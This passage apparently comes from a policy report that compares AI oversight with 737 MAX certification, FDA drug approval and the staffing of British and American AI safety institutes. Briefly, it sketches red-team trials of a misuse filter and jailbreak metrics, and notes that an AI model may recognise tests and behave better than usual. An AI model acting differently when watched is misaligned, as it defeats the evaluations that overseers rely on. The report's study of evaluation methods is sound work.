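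Several FAA officials described cases in which managers sided with Boeing after the agency's technical experts had judged a design potentially unsafe. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

These failures need different remedies. A law can require a company to explain its design, and a budget can pay for engineers who understand the explanation. Neither would have helped the representative who already understood the danger in 2016 but could not make Boeing change the design and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had the superior knowledge that the expertise argument credits to companies, but its commercial aims counted for more, as economic models of delegation would predict when the company's and the regulator's aims are far apart.

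The international reviewers thought that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. They pointed out that most aviation authorities rely on it, and did not conclude that the FAA should stop delegating.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. Once the FAA looked for people with the skills to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, it found them, and it appointed an independent board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing.

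In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the act:

- requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew;
- stops the FAA from delegating decisions on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond;
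- gives the FAA a say over who joins an ODA unit, and provides FAA advisers whom members can contact directly;
- bans companies from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA;
- authorises money for the FAA to recruit engineers and other specialists.

The second of these would have caught the four-second assumption, provided that the FAA questioned its own guidance as well as Boeing's analysis.

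The act also set up an expert panel to examine companies with ODAs. The panel reported in February 2024, and some of its members discussed its 53 recommendations at a U.S. Senate hearing that April. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left less room for retaliation, but managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay or by ranking them badly in layoff decisions. Although the act bans interference, employees who act for the regulator still depend on the company for their careers.

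The FAA also took back the job of certifying some finished aircraft. Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing, which raised further doubts about how Boeing checked its own production.

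Even so, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. That September it let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for both models, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If FAA inspectors consistently found more faults in their weeks than Boeing found in its own, the agency could estimate how lenient the company was.

### Judging the people instead of the machine

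The sociologist John Downer doubts that a regulator could ever do without this kind of trust. His *Trust and Technology* (2010) uses the FAA's type certification to argue that the agency delegates because it has to, not just because it lacks staff or has grown too close to the industry. Rules and tests cannot settle whether a complex machine is safe, because someone has to judge whether a test resembles real use closely enough and whether an analysis has left anything out. Those judgements depend on tacit knowledge that builds up among the machine's designers. Regulators therefore leave the technical questions to the designers and assess whether they are trustworthy.

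The pilots' reaction times illustrate his point. A test pilot who expects a fault can respond within four seconds, so an aircraft may pass its test and still be dangerous for an airline crew that doesn't expect one. No rule can list every such difference between tests and ordinary flights. The 747-400 also fits his account. FAA engineers could not assess its flight management system, so they relied on Boeing's designees, and that trust seems to have been justified.

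If Downer is right, a regulator will depend on the industry even if it hires more engineers. This is a stronger form of the developers' argument than Schmidt's, because it applies even to a skilled regulator. But it doesn't follow that the regulator should trust whoever knows most. Choosing whom to trust becomes one of its main tasks, and the FAA made that task harder when it moved from appointing individual designees to approving a company that picked them. To judge people, an agency needs to know them, hear from them directly and notice when their employer is pressuring them.

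The 737 MAX also suggests that the FAA could have judged more for itself before reaching Downer's barrier. The agency left Boeing to answer questions that FAA staff could have answered with better documents and more time. The 1980 panel proposed a middle course in which a central team of FAA experts would examine the main ideas of a design and leave the details to designees. The FAA never tried this on the scale the panel wanted, so nobody knows how much more it could have judged for itself.

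### How much the safety record proves

Commercial aviation's record is the best evidence for delegation. Christopher Hart, who chaired the 2019 review, noted in his covering letter that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design does not appear to have been the cause.

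Flying became safer while the FAA delegated a growing share of its certification work, so extensive delegation is compatible with very high safety. The record cannot show that delegation caused the improvement, because pilot training, air traffic control and lessons from earlier accidents also contributed. Most other aviation authorities delegate too, so there is little to compare the FAA's record with.

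Aircraft makers have unusually strong reasons to be careful. A crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and airlines can buy from a competitor. These incentives did not prevent the failures on the MAX. An AI developer may face weaker incentives when the people harmed are not its customers.

On paper, Boeing's unit members had a stronger position than the internal teams AI companies promised in the White House accord, because the unit members acted for a government agency whose rules protected them from undue pressure. The accord gave an AI company's team no regulator to report to if it found a fault and failed to persuade its managers.

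Aircraft makers usually change their designs slowly, so engineers can learn from millions of earlier flights. MCAS departed from that pattern by using the stabiliser, which normally balances the aircraft, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA should have been involved because this use was new. Some other aviation authorities decide what to examine themselves based on how critical a feature is, how new it is and how similar features have performed. An AI regulator could use the same test to choose which safeguards to check itself and which to leave to developers' staff.

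## Medicines regulation: setting the standard of proof

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. The company develops the drug and runs the trials, so it knows far more about the product than any official. But the FDA decides what counts as proof, and its own staff check the evidence. The aviation regulator, by contrast, leaves most such checks to manufacturers' engineers.

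### What the reviewers check

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. When it wants to test the drug in people, an ethics board reviews the plan, and the FDA has 30 days to put the trial on hold, according to the National Academies. Trials then usually go through three phases, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes in a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA:

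| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Find a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Up to two years | See whether the drug works and what side effects it has |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Measure benefits and harms in a larger group |

Before a trial, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether the drug worked, such as the number of heart attacks. This makes it harder for the company to search the results afterwards for a measure that happens to look good.

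After the trials, the company applies for approval and a team of FDA scientists divides up the evidence. Pharmacologists study the animal tests and what the drug does in the body. Physicians weigh the benefits and harms to patients, and statisticians work out whether chance could explain the results. Chemists check what the drug contains and whether the factory can make every batch the same. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets traced about 40% of the FDA's rejection letters in 2025 to problems with manufacturing or factories, according to Particle.news' *FDA Drug Approvals Slowed in Q3 as Missed Deadlines and CRLs Rose*.

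The company also hands over data on individual patients, which lets reviewers redo its calculations. An older FDA guide, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, explains that a physician may disagree with the company about which patients to count, or may examine a group the company did not analyse separately. If the physician gets a different result, a statistician may recalculate it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 40 of 100 recover on a placebo. Twenty patients on the drug stop taking it because it makes them ill, and none of those 20 recovers. If the company leaves them out, it can report a recovery rate of 50% for the drug (40 out of 80) and 40% for the placebo. A reviewer who includes them will find a recovery rate of 40% for both, and so no benefit from the drug.

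Something similar happened with Avandia, GSK's diabetes drug. FDA reviewer Thomas Marciniak reported that at least a dozen patients on the drug in a major trial had serious heart problems that GSK had not counted as adverse events, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). Nobody could have found those patients in GSK's totals. Other FDA officials disagreed about what to do, and the agency published their conflicting memos.

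Each reviewer writes a separate evaluation and recommendation, and a director makes the decision. Craven (2025) reports in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* that cancer researchers in Beijing have called for regulators to publish their reviews of trial data alongside the results that companies and investigators publish.

### From testimonials to trials

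In the early 1930s the FDA could not demand any evidence before a drug went on sale. To stop someone selling a useless cure, it had to prove in court that the seller meant to deceive people. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the FDA historian Junod describes a seller who marketed Banbar, an extract of the horsetail plant, as a treatment for diabetes, although insulin was already available. He defended himself with letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the court accepted that he had not intended fraud.

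Doctors had tried a private solution in 1905, when the American Medical Association set up a council that charged manufacturers a fee to evaluate their drugs and gave a seal to those it accepted. Only drugs with the seal could be advertised in the association's journal. The council wanted evidence from clinical studies but had no money to fund them and no authority to require them. The private bodies Ball proposes for AI could have the same difficulty if developers are free to stay out.

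In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous relative of antifreeze and sold it without testing it. More than 100 people died. The FDA could act against the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. The act called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not specify any. A company could start selling if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

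Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, FDA scientists published an article on how to design trials and analyse the data. The article carried a disclaimer that its outline was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". Junod notes that the agency did not use its powers to regulate trial methods until 1961.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology, joined the FDA in 1960 as one of a handful of medical officers. One of the first applications she reviewed was for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that, despite constant pressure from the company, she refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate.

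Merrell, the American company that wanted to sell the drug, had supplied too few reports from doctors, and most of those were testimonials, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Kelsey also noticed that the drug made people sleepy but did not put animals to sleep even in huge doses, which suggested that different bodies might process it differently. As a researcher in Chicago, she had seen drugs affect pregnant rabbits differently from other rabbits. Then a British medical journal reported painful nerve damage in patients, which she thought a simple sleeping pill should not cause. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how she asked for more data every 60 days.

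Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* points out that Kelsey had no data of her own to prove the drug unsafe. She did not need any, because the 1938 act also let officials reject an application if the tests were inadequate. Neither Kelsey nor Merrell knew that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects in Europe. Although the company knew more about its product, Kelsey had a better understanding of what it had failed to find out.

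About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to the birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. The United States avoided most of the harm, but companies could still send unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients, and officials tied 17 births there to the drug.

Her story helped to change the law, partly because politicians used it well. The FDA had helped to draft Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen the agency, but the bill was failing in Congress. In July 1962 his subcommittee leaked the story to *The Washington Post*, according to a former FDA employee writing in *Asterisk*. Congress passed the bill that October.

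The 1962 amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, adds that a company now had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before it could proceed if the FDA did not respond.

A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. In the best kind, researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, so that doctors cannot give the new drug to the patients most likely to recover. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill did this after the Second World War with streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of it for everyone, which helped justify leaving some patients without it. American researchers had plenty of the drug and could treat their patients more effectively,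 but their data were less conclusive.

In 1970 the FDA recognised three types of trial data in its regulations, including comparisons with the records of earlier patients. It had taken 32 years to get from a broad duty to test drugs to a detailed standard of proof. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same progression for AI. But in medicine the delay let drugs that did not work onto the market, and the FDA had to remove them after 1962.

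### Teaching the industry how to test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter tells this history in *Reputation and Power* (Princeton University Press, 2010). He argues that the FDA got its power mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he said the agency can give companies orders and keep a drug off the market, but also has "conceptual power", the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medical research. His examples include the three phases of clinical trials, which other countries have copied.

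The reviewer in Asterisk gives more examples. Pharmacology became an essential part of drug development because the FDA demanded it. Some companies were already using randomised trials before 1962, but the FDA made them normal. It later did the same for registering trials in advance and for correcting the statistics when researchers test many outcomes at once. Academics had developed many of these ideas, and FDA staff turned them into requirements.

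Medicines regulation is a problem for the premise that whoever knows most should set the standard. A drug company knows its own compound best, but it is not necessarily the best judge of how to test compounds in general. FDA reviewers see applications from many companies and can learn which kinds of evidence tend to mislead, just as outside testers of AI can learn from comparing several developers' models.

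However, *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that the FDA has at one time or another delegated almost every part of its reviews to outside advisers or other bodies. The agency has always kept the final decision on approval, though.

### Paying for expertise

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications. Meadows reports that the money let the agency increase its review staff by 60%. In return, the FDA agreed to targets, such as completing reviews within ten months by 2002. Fees from all the industries it oversees now provide about half of its budget, which was around $8 billion in 2023.

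Companies also teach the FDA about their products. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech did not ask whether the FDA would accept the endpoints of one of its trials, and was shocked when the agency rejected the product. The FDA now routinely meets companies to explain what evidence it wants. Companies have good reason to answer its questions because they cannot sell a drug until they convince it. A former FDA chief counsel told the Ada Lovelace Institute that, since industry has the burden of proof, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". AI developers currently have much less to gain from educating a regulator.

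The FDA can consult committees of outside scientists, patients and other representatives on difficult cases. The best experts often have ties to the industry, so the FDA regularly waives its conflict-of-interest rules to include them. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told KFF Health News that committee meetings on individual drugs were redundant because the agency had started publishing its rejection letters. By November 2026 the agency appeared to have paused publishing the letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

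Critics think the fees have made the agency too friendly to the companies that pay them. After the fees began, the consumer group Public Citizen called for medical officers to be better protected from pressure by industry, Congress and their own managers. A study led by Carpenter found that rushing to meet deadlines resulted in more safety problems after approval, though the FDA disagreed. He would keep the fees but call them a tax, and stop tying them to the agency's performance. That seems a sensible design for an AI regulator too, since it would fund experts without paying them to hurry.

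Reviewers can also leave for jobs in the industry. The agency then loses their skills, and some reviewers may be reluctant to annoy a company they hope to work for.

Other critics say the FDA is too slow and demanding. In the 1960s and 1970s many drugs reached patients in Europe before those in the United States. A series of trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. In the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access, and for some drugs the FDA began to accept fewer trials or quicker measures of success. The reviewer in Asterisk thinks the modern agency is far better than the one Carpenter most admires, and says it has been the fastest in the world in recent years.

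Expertise in pharmacology does not settle every case, because how much uncertainty a dying patient should accept is partly a question of values. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it helped. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA’s ‘close call’ approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes a study of 22 "close call" applications, which found that the FDA applied its standards inconsistently and sometimes reversed a rejection without new evidence.

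### Vioxx and the limits of trials

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. By 2004 there was growing evidence that it caused heart attacks and strokes, but the agency was slow to act. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

Officials regarded Merck, the maker of Vioxx, as a company of considerable scientific integrity. Carpenter's book suggests that this may have made them more willing to approve the drug despite early warning signs. Downer thought such trust unavoidable in aviation, and Vioxx shows that it can go wrong even at an agency with its own experts and access to the data.

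Even good trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that it won't occur in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. The FDA therefore monitors drugs after approval and can require further studies. But a company has much less reason to hurry once it is selling the drug. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule.

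### The staff cuts of 2025

On 1 April 2025 the US health department dismissed 3,500 FDA employees. Officials said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors, but in *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products*, the lawyers Dunn, Florence and colleagues (2025) expected companies to receive less guidance and to find approval dates harder to predict. Axios' *Drug industry worries about FDA delays* (2025) reported that drug companies were worried too. They had paid for predictable reviews and did not want a weaker regulator.

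The measured effects were mixed. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* describes an Endpoints News analysis of all 53 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025. Reviewers met nearly all their deadlines. Only two reviews took more than 12 months, both because the agency needed time to assess new data.

RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA's approval rate fell to 73% in the third quarter, from an average of about 87%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The FDA missed 11% of its deadlines, up from 4%. Both analyses could be right, because the first covered only drugs that the FDA had approved and so left out any still waiting. RBC's figures cover a single quarter, and some of the rejections may have been justified.

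Neither analysis could show whether the reviews had become less thorough, and any decline might take years to emerge. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, said that recovery was "not just about hiring numbers of people" and that the qualifications of those who had left mattered (Precision Medicine Online). The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also has no permanent head, and some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 1 December 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

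### Could AI have an FDA?

In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future AI models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The June order ruled out a mandatory licence, but Just Security points out that a compulsory system would need the kind of benchmark for cyber abilities the order sets up.

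Some opponents object to approval in principle. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech could violate the First Amendment. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that officials would punish companies they disliked. Political leaders at the FDA have recently overruled staff, which makes that fear more credible. An AI regulator would need published criteria and courts that could review its decisions.

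It is also hard to say what a developer would have to prove. A drug has a stated use, a fixed composition and effects that doctors can measure, whereas a frontier model has countless uses and its developer can change it at any time. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit particular applications of AI better than the underlying models, because nobody can list in advance all the harm a general model might do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval regulation for frontier AI, lists demonstration among five groups of challenges and treats many of the difficulties as open empirical questions.

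The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts and looked mainly at high-risk medical devices, still recommends approval before release, though it accepts that the standards do not exist yet. Regulators would begin with lighter approval requirements and strict demands for information, then set firm thresholds as they learned. As with a safety case, the developer would have the burden of proof. This resembles how medicines regulation developed between 1938 and 1970, though AI regulators would have to move much faster.

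### A controlled trial for a safeguard

A safeguard usually has a single purpose, even if the model does not. For example, a developer might claim that a filter stops people without specialist training from getting help with biological weapons. A regulator could test that claim much as the FDA tests a claim about a drug.

Suppose the developer recruited 200 people with similar skills and randomly assigned half to use the model with the filter and half to use the same model without it. The regulator and the developer would agree on the endpoint beforehand, such as the share of people who obtained usable instructions within 20 hours. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which version had produced them. If 60 of 100 people succeeded without the filter and 6 of 100 with it, the filter would have cut the success rate by 90%. The trial could also measure side effects by counting how many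 harmless biology questions each version refused.

For safety, the testers would work on a harmless substitute for a real weapon. Medicine makes a similar compromise. Since 1992 the FDA has formally been able to approve some drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to confirm the benefit, whereas nobody may ever be able to confirm how many attacks a filter prevented.

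In some ways this trial would be easier than a drug trial. It would take weeks, and the regulator could run it without relying on the developer's data. The developer could repeat it after changing the model. For medical software, the FDA can agree in advance on which changes a company may make without new approval, and an AI regulator could do the same for minor updates.

But unlike diseases, attackers learn from one another. If one of the six successful testers published a method that worked every time, the filter could soon be useless against everyone. The average success rate is therefore a poor endpoint on its own. The cost of finding the first universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI estimated for four leading models, is probably a better one.

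Very rare failures are also hard to rule out here. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million failed attacks, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had tried.

A trial of training meant to stop a model from deceiving people would be harder still to run. In a drug trial, researchers don't tell patients or doctors who has received the placebo, because their expectations could affect the results. An AI model may be able to work out that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The FDA's methods offer no ready solution to this problem because drugs cannot detect a trial. Regulators could try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, and they would also need to monitor the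 model's behavior after release. FDA officials already want repeated monitoring of medical AI where it is used and special methods for evaluating language models, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*.

When the risks of a treatment are unclear, as with gene editing, the FDA may allow only small trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests releasing a new AI model to a small group of vetted researchers first. That would limit the damage if the model misbehaved, but a small group might never create the conditions that cause it to misbehave.

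## AI safety institutes and their hiring of former lab staff

A government that lacks experts on frontier models can try to hire them from the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States have both done this since 2023 through their AI safety institutes. The more of these experts a regulator can hire, the weaker the developers' claim that only they have the expertise to set safeguard standards.

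### How many people a regulator needs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated the number in *Public vs Private Bodies* by comparing nine auditing systems in other industries, eight of them American and one European. These cover airliners, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They use "audit" to mean both open-ended testing and checks against a rule.

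The researchers scored each industry on how serious and uncertain its risks are, how hard it is to verify a firm's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how much a few firms dominate. Some measures are crude. They used the number of Google News results to measure public concern and a typical salary to measure how rare the skill is. Nuclear cybersecurity, for example, has a "catastrophic" potential for harm but scores only medium for skill, because an analyst earns about $122,000. They then compared these scores with how much of each industry's auditing is done by public bodies.

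Public bodies tend to do more of the checking themselves when the risks are serious, the information is sensitive and the firms are few. Private auditors check most company accounts and radio devices, because there are too many for officials to check and mistakes do less harm. The researchers therefore want officials, or specialists whom officials appoint, to test AI models for the gravest risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard benchmarks and check a company's governance and security. Their role would be smaller than that of Ball's licensed private bodies.

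One staffing estimate scaled the number of auditing staff at each American public body to the size of the country's generative AI industry, then about $25 billion. By this method, a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditors. The estimate also assumed that some tests would need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat, so an agency testing three companies' models for five threats at once could need 180 people.

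Stein and colleagues call these figures rough and accept that an industry's size may not track its need for audits. A frontier model needs the same tests whether it sells well or badly. More seriously, the study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the auditing works. It assumes that a system tends to be effective when it suits the industry's risks. Aviation ranks high in the study for public involvement, yet the FAA left most of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. A body staffed like existing regulators could have the same shortages.

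The kind of staff matters as much as the number. More than 70% of the people on the FDA's auditing teams are technical specialists, because the agency examines complex products itself. A body that only supervises private auditors can employ more generalists. An AI regulator that tested models itself would have to recruit most of its staff from the small group of people the labs also want to hire.

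### Britain's recruits

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. Several of its leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

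AISI cannot compete with the labs on pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the red team, was 25 when the newspaper visited in May 2026 and had chosen AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

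A government can attract about a hundred capable people at a fraction of the market rate. The next few hundred may be harder to find, since the people most willing to accept much lower pay have probably already applied. Britain had a similar shortage of nuclear inspectors in the 2000s and gave their agency more freedom to set pay.

Salaries do not limit AISI's size. The table shows how many people each budget could employ at AISI's £145,000 salary ceiling if it paid for nothing else. Real numbers would be much lower because testing also needs computing power, offices and support staff.

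| Yearly budget | People at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| US centre's regular budget ($10 million) | 51 |
| US centre under a bill in Congress ($20 million) | 103 |
| AISI (£66 million, about $89 million) | 455 |
| US centre under a more ambitious draft bill ($100 million) | 513 |

Britain could therefore afford a team of the size Stein and colleagues suggest, if it could find the people. The United States could not afford one on its present budget.

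AISI's work on Mythos shows what it gains from its staff. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. AISI may have had the model before the announcement, so the work may have taken longer than six days. In the following weeks, it also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled hacker would usually need.

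These achievements are in evaluating models, and AISI has no regulatory power to make a developer act on what it finds. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, although the institute's website mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safeguards with AISI but keep their training methods secret. In that case, AISI's knowledge of training would come largely from its own research and from what its recruits learned in their old jobs.

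### The American centre

The US institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now called CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think the institute has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

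But the US centre is small. Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding. That estimate puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the regular $10 million, which it puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget.

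The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report in which anonymous sources said he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

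Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that the department was still bringing Burns on board when it picked someone else. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Whichever account is right, lab researchers now have reason to wonder whether their employer's disputes with the government could keep them out of a government job.

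The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk noted that this was the second change of leadership in that time. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

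Expertise had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable in June, the biggest decision of the summer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved before the restriction, and his staff seem to have tested a model days earlier. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem in 1971, when it employed people who understood reactor cooling but did not let them decide.

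Transformer also points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but credit the American centre with none. The centre may have reported flaws privately, but the lack of credit makes it hard for outsiders to tell how good its work is.

### The halt to published reports

In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out the new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the centre's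 reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. He also noted that the order gives classified testing of models' cyber abilities to other agencies.

The centre kept publishing some work during the pause. NIST's list of that work includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second published as recently as August. It also includes advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system helps people do something they could not easily do without it. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports about American models, which matter most for judging American developers.

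Secrecy makes recruitment harder because researchers build their reputations by publishing. AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, but publishes enough for outsiders to judge its methods.

In November ABC News reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think a closer tie to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could become both more influential and less independent.

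OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that may have to wait for officials before it launches a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, has good reason to want those officials to be competent. Drug companies worried about cuts at the FDA for a similar reason.

Congress has considered protecting the centre's role. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write that role into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private bodies that audit developers. Legal status would help with recruitment, because people are more likely to leave a well-paid job for an office that the next administration cannot easily close, but it would not oblige developers to follow the centre's advice.

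The European Union has the opposite problem, since its AI Office has strong legal powers but had only 36 people to evaluate models in August. None of the three governments yet has both a large technical team and the legal power to use it.

### What the institutes have specified

Both institutes have tried writing standards, which takes a different skill from testing models. Their documents give some idea of how much hired experts can accomplish.

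AISI wrote its guidance before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It drew on its own tests of several companies' safeguards and consulted developers. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they are meant to stop and what the developer assumes about those attackers.
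2. List the planned safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep malicious people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-team results, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write a justification for outsiders to review and criticise.

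For the first step, AISI suggests turning a company's own policies into requirements. If the policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them. This is clearer than the policy, and a tester can try to show that the safeguards don't meet it. But the developer decides which attackers the safeguards must stop. A company that plans only for amateurs who spend an afternoon trying could meet its own requirement with a weak filter. An assessor would at least see that assumption in writing and could object to it.

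The guidance comes with a template of questions for developers. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which AISI published later, gives an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. All of this is voluntary. The developer decides how much protection is enough, picks the safeguards and judges whether they suffice, though AISI encourages it to let others check. AISI's staff could surely have proposed a minimum level of protection, as FAR.AI later did. But AISI has no power to enforce a minimum and needs companies to keep giving it access, so it may have seen little point in starting with one.

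The American document is longer and more detailed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, has seven objectives, from identifying a model's possible misuses before training it to disclosing how the company manages the risk. Each objective comes with suggested practices and a list of documents that would show whether a company had followed them.

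Much of the advice concerns mistakes that a reader of a company's report could easily miss. The draft recommends, for example, that a developer:

- give red-teamers at least as much information about the model as a real attacker would have;
- make the red team's task easier if it has less time or expertise than real attackers, so that the test does not flatter the safeguard;
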